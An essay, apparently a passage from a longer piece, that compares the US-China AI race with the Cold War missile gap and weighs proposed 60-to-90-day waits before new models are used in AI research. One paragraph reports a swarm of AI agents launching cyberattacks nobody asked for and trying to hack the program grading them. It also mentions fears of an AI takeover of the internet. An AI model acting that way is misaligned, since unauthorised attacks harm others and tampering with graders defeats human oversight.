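In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. The Soviets planned to install 40 launchers there for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, at a time when they had 38 ICBM launchers. This would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles that could hit the United States, much faster than building new ICBMs would have. Those figures support the view of historians who think Khrushchev was trying to correct an imbalance that Gilpatric had just made public.

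Khrushchev said in his memoirs that he put missiles in Cuba mainly to protect it, after Cuban exiles backed by the CIA invaded in April 1961. Some historians think he wanted a bargaining chip over Berlin. He also resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which Kennedy secretly agreed to remove as part of the settlement. These motives are compatible, and Khrushchev also said that the missiles in Cuba would help to even the balance of power. The Jupiters are the clearest link to the American error about the missile gap, since the United States had ordered them in the rush after Sputnik.

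The larger Soviet response came later. The Soviet Union passed the American total of 1,054 ICBMs around 1969 and had about 1,600, counting those under construction, when an arms control agreement froze both forces in 1972. People often explain this build-up as a reaction to the Soviet humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis. But the Soviet government approved development of the SS-9, one of its main new missiles, in April 1962, six months before the crisis, which suggests that the humiliation is not the full explanation. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the American build-up. However, a country that was only reacting would probably have stopped when it drew level, and the Soviet Union kept building. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's Secretary of Defense, complained that the Soviets built whether the United States was building or cutting.

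According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American sprint also did harm by bringing ICBMs sooner than they otherwise would have arrived. A president now has only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. That would be a harm even if the Soviet Union had not reacted at all.

### AI policies and the estimates behind them

American estimates of the US lead over China in AI fell sharply twice, after the releases of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. If estimates drive policy, American policy should have changed at those times.

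Estimates of China's progress in AI mostly don't explain US deregulation. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on safety reporting by AI companies as one of his first acts in office, as Arbel and Tokson recount, and a few days later ordered officials to change policies that might hold AI back. He took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before it shook the stock market, so neither order is likely to have been a response to it. The White House's AI Action Plan continued in the same direction six months later. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards, which is a reason to hurry whatever the size of the lead.

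Senator Chuck Schumer similarly warned that if America falls behind on AI it "will fall behind everywhere". Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. A prize that large would justify almost any effort at almost any estimated gap.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the armed forces to put AI into various military systems and said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By alignment he meant whether an AI system does what people want. This argument should depend on the size of the gap, since moving slowly is less risky if China is far behind. Hegseth did not say how large a US lead would change his mind.

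The United States has also maintained export controls under very different estimates of its lead. It first restricted advanced chips when some experts thought it was three years ahead, and it tightened the rules in November 2026, when most estimates were between three and eight months. Amodei wants Congress to go further, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three more bills he supports on chips and chipmaking equipment. The November rule on overseas data centres may be an exception. It came four months after Kimi K3, which Moonshot had reportedly developed on rented chips, and surprise at the model probably made officials more willing to block such rentals.

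The behaviour of the AI companies is even harder to fit into Richardson's equations. When Kimi K3 appeared, the American lead looked shorter than ever. About two weeks later, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to deliberately slow AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown.

Amodei gave two reasons, and neither was about China. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within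 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had also paused training its most capable models that month, though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it disclosed this only at the end of November.

### Competition that would remain without China

Amodei's second essay on the subject describes a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If that is right, each American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. One person quoted by Scientific American said that, even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down.

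Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its shares fell below their initial price the week before Amodei's second essay came out. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research, but Anthropic has committed to only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Some sceptics also see a commercial motive in Anthropic's caution. Scientific American notes that one of the company's calls for a pause came days after it filed confidentially to sell shares.

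In Richardson's model, these motives are part of g. With the numbers used above and no rival, the first country would still settle at 10, half the level it reaches when it faces an equal rival and estimates it accurately. Nobody has measured the equivalent share for AI, but a regulator who wanted American companies to slow down could not succeed just by persuading them that China was far behind.

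### Whether race claims make themselves true

Arbel and Tokson think the AI race may be a "hyperstition", a term they borrow for a belief that comes true because people act on it. American officials say there is a race and invest more. Chinese officials see that investment as a threat and invest more too, which gives the Americans the evidence of a race that they lacked at the start. Richardson's model gives the same result, because one side's mistaken estimate leads the other to arm even if the other's own estimate is accurate.

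Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. So the last step of the spiral has mostly not happened, even though American officials began talking about a race several years ago. Beijing may react weakly (a small l), or it may not yet have taken the American talk seriously.

A leader can also strengthen its follower without frightening it. OpenAI's release of o1, for example, showed DeepSeek and others that the model's approach would pay off, even though OpenAI said little about how it worked. The Bulletin similarly argues that without the American sprint to build the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union would have had no American secrets to steal and could not have built its own bomb so quickly. Richardson's equations include neither effect, because in them the second country builds only in response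 to what it sees or already wants. The gap can therefore narrow even if Chinese leaders never decide to race.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

The estimated gap matters much more directly to Amodei's latest proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggests a law that would make companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model with much greater capabilities to improve later frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The purpose is to keep AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check the results.

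| Length of wait | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 6% |
| 60 days | 65% | 25% |
| 90 days | 97% | 37% |

*How much of the American lead a wait would use up, under simple assumptions. The 93 days are Raschka's measurement and the eight months CAISI's.*

Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months, so 90 days is between a quarter and a half of it. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That argument is much easier to accept if the lead is eight months than if it is three.

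The table rests on several doubtful assumptions. One is that a wait sets American companies back by its full length, and only once. Another is that Chinese developers keep up their present pace without a wait of their own. A third is that the lag between released models is the same as the lag between the models companies use internally.

During a 90-day wait, American companies could continue their research with their previous models, but their lead in research tools would shrink. If China matches each American model after 93 days, American researchers could start using a new model only three days before Chinese researchers had one as good. The American companies would still have a better model to sell, and more chips. If China took eight months instead, American research tools would stay about five months ahead.

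But the wait would apply to every new generation of models, so the delays could add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Eli Lifland of that group published similar results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

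A delay of 126 days is a month longer than the shorter estimate of the US lead, 93 days, so it would be too long for someone worried about China. Yet it is much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September slowing down would give safety researchers. Even CAISI's estimate of the lead, eight months, is less than one extra year. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

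If American companies slowed down, China's pace might also fall, because part of its progress derives from American models and methods, as *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also argues. If half of China's progress (an illustrative figure) came from these sources and stopped during a 90-day American delay, Chinese companies would gain 45 days instead of 90, and a 93-day American lead would shrink to 48 days. China's slowdown would come late, because its developers could keep learning for a while from models that American companies had already released.

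The proposal has a gap that could help Chinese developers. The passage Lifland quotes restricts how companies use a new model in AI research but does not mention selling it. If a company sold the model during the wait, a Chinese developer that got access could use it for research immediately, while the company that built it could not. Keeping the model off the market during the wait would prevent this, but the company would lose revenue.

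Anthropic's other recent delay shows that a long postponement can have little effect on progress. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls that delay very substantial, and six weeks is 45 percent of a 93-day lead. By Lifland's modelling, it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and, if the model is even roughly right, lost little progress by doing so.

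Lifland and colleagues have suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. That is longer than even CAISI's estimate of the lag, so Chinese laboratories could use better models in their research than American law allowed American laboratories to use. Someone who supports such a wait has to believe either that American chips would make up for this disadvantage or that China would agree to slow down too.

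### Racing a distant rival or pausing before a close one

Charles Glaser, a political scientist quoted by the Bulletin, uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that poorly suits a state's situation. Such a build-up costs money. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American economic output in 1944, when the country was at war and could have used the resources elsewhere. People who fear a needless AI race worry more about safety. Arbel and Tokson expect hurried companies to skip tests, and armed forces to hand decisions to AI systems because they act faster than people. They also warn that a country might attack first if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon.

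A needless race wastes money and adds risk, but those who fear pausing think losing a race would be worse, because it could leave the United States permanently subordinate. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that what matters is who wins. Amodei shares part of this view and opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

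Suppose that pausing when a rival is close would do four times as much harm as racing when the rival is distant. Pausing is then the better choice if the chance that the rival is close is below 20 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 15 percent should both pause, and finding out which of them is right would not change that decision. Better estimates matter most to people near the 20 percent threshold.

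Rendall and colleagues would object that the example leaves out the worst danger of racing, which is losing control of the AI. That could happen whether or not the rival is close. If racing does the same harm in both cases, the threshold for racing rises from 20 to 25 percent. If racing is as bad as being overtaken, pausing is better at any estimate of the gap. Lag figures therefore matter little to people who put a high probability on losing control, and they also matter little to people who think that whoever comes first will rule the world.

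Much of this disagreement is about whether a small lead would grow. If self-improving AI gets better at an accelerating rate, a three-month lead could become decisive, and giving it up would be reckless. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because extra computing power usually brings diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader. If they are right, a company that lost three months would mostly lose customers. Estimates of the present lag cannot settle the question, because they are based on models that cannot yet build their successors without people.

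A small gap may also be dangerous in itself. One study in Hatz's review models a technology race and finds that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. It also finds that spending on safety can sometimes raise the risk by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner. So news that China is only weeks behind is a reason to look for a way for both sides to slow down, even if it also sounds like a reason to speed up.

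A close race might make such an agreement easier to reach. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Another study in Hatz's review argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American advantage, and that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, similarly expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a deal that binds both countries. The two governments have made a modest start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which either can use whether or not it is ahead.
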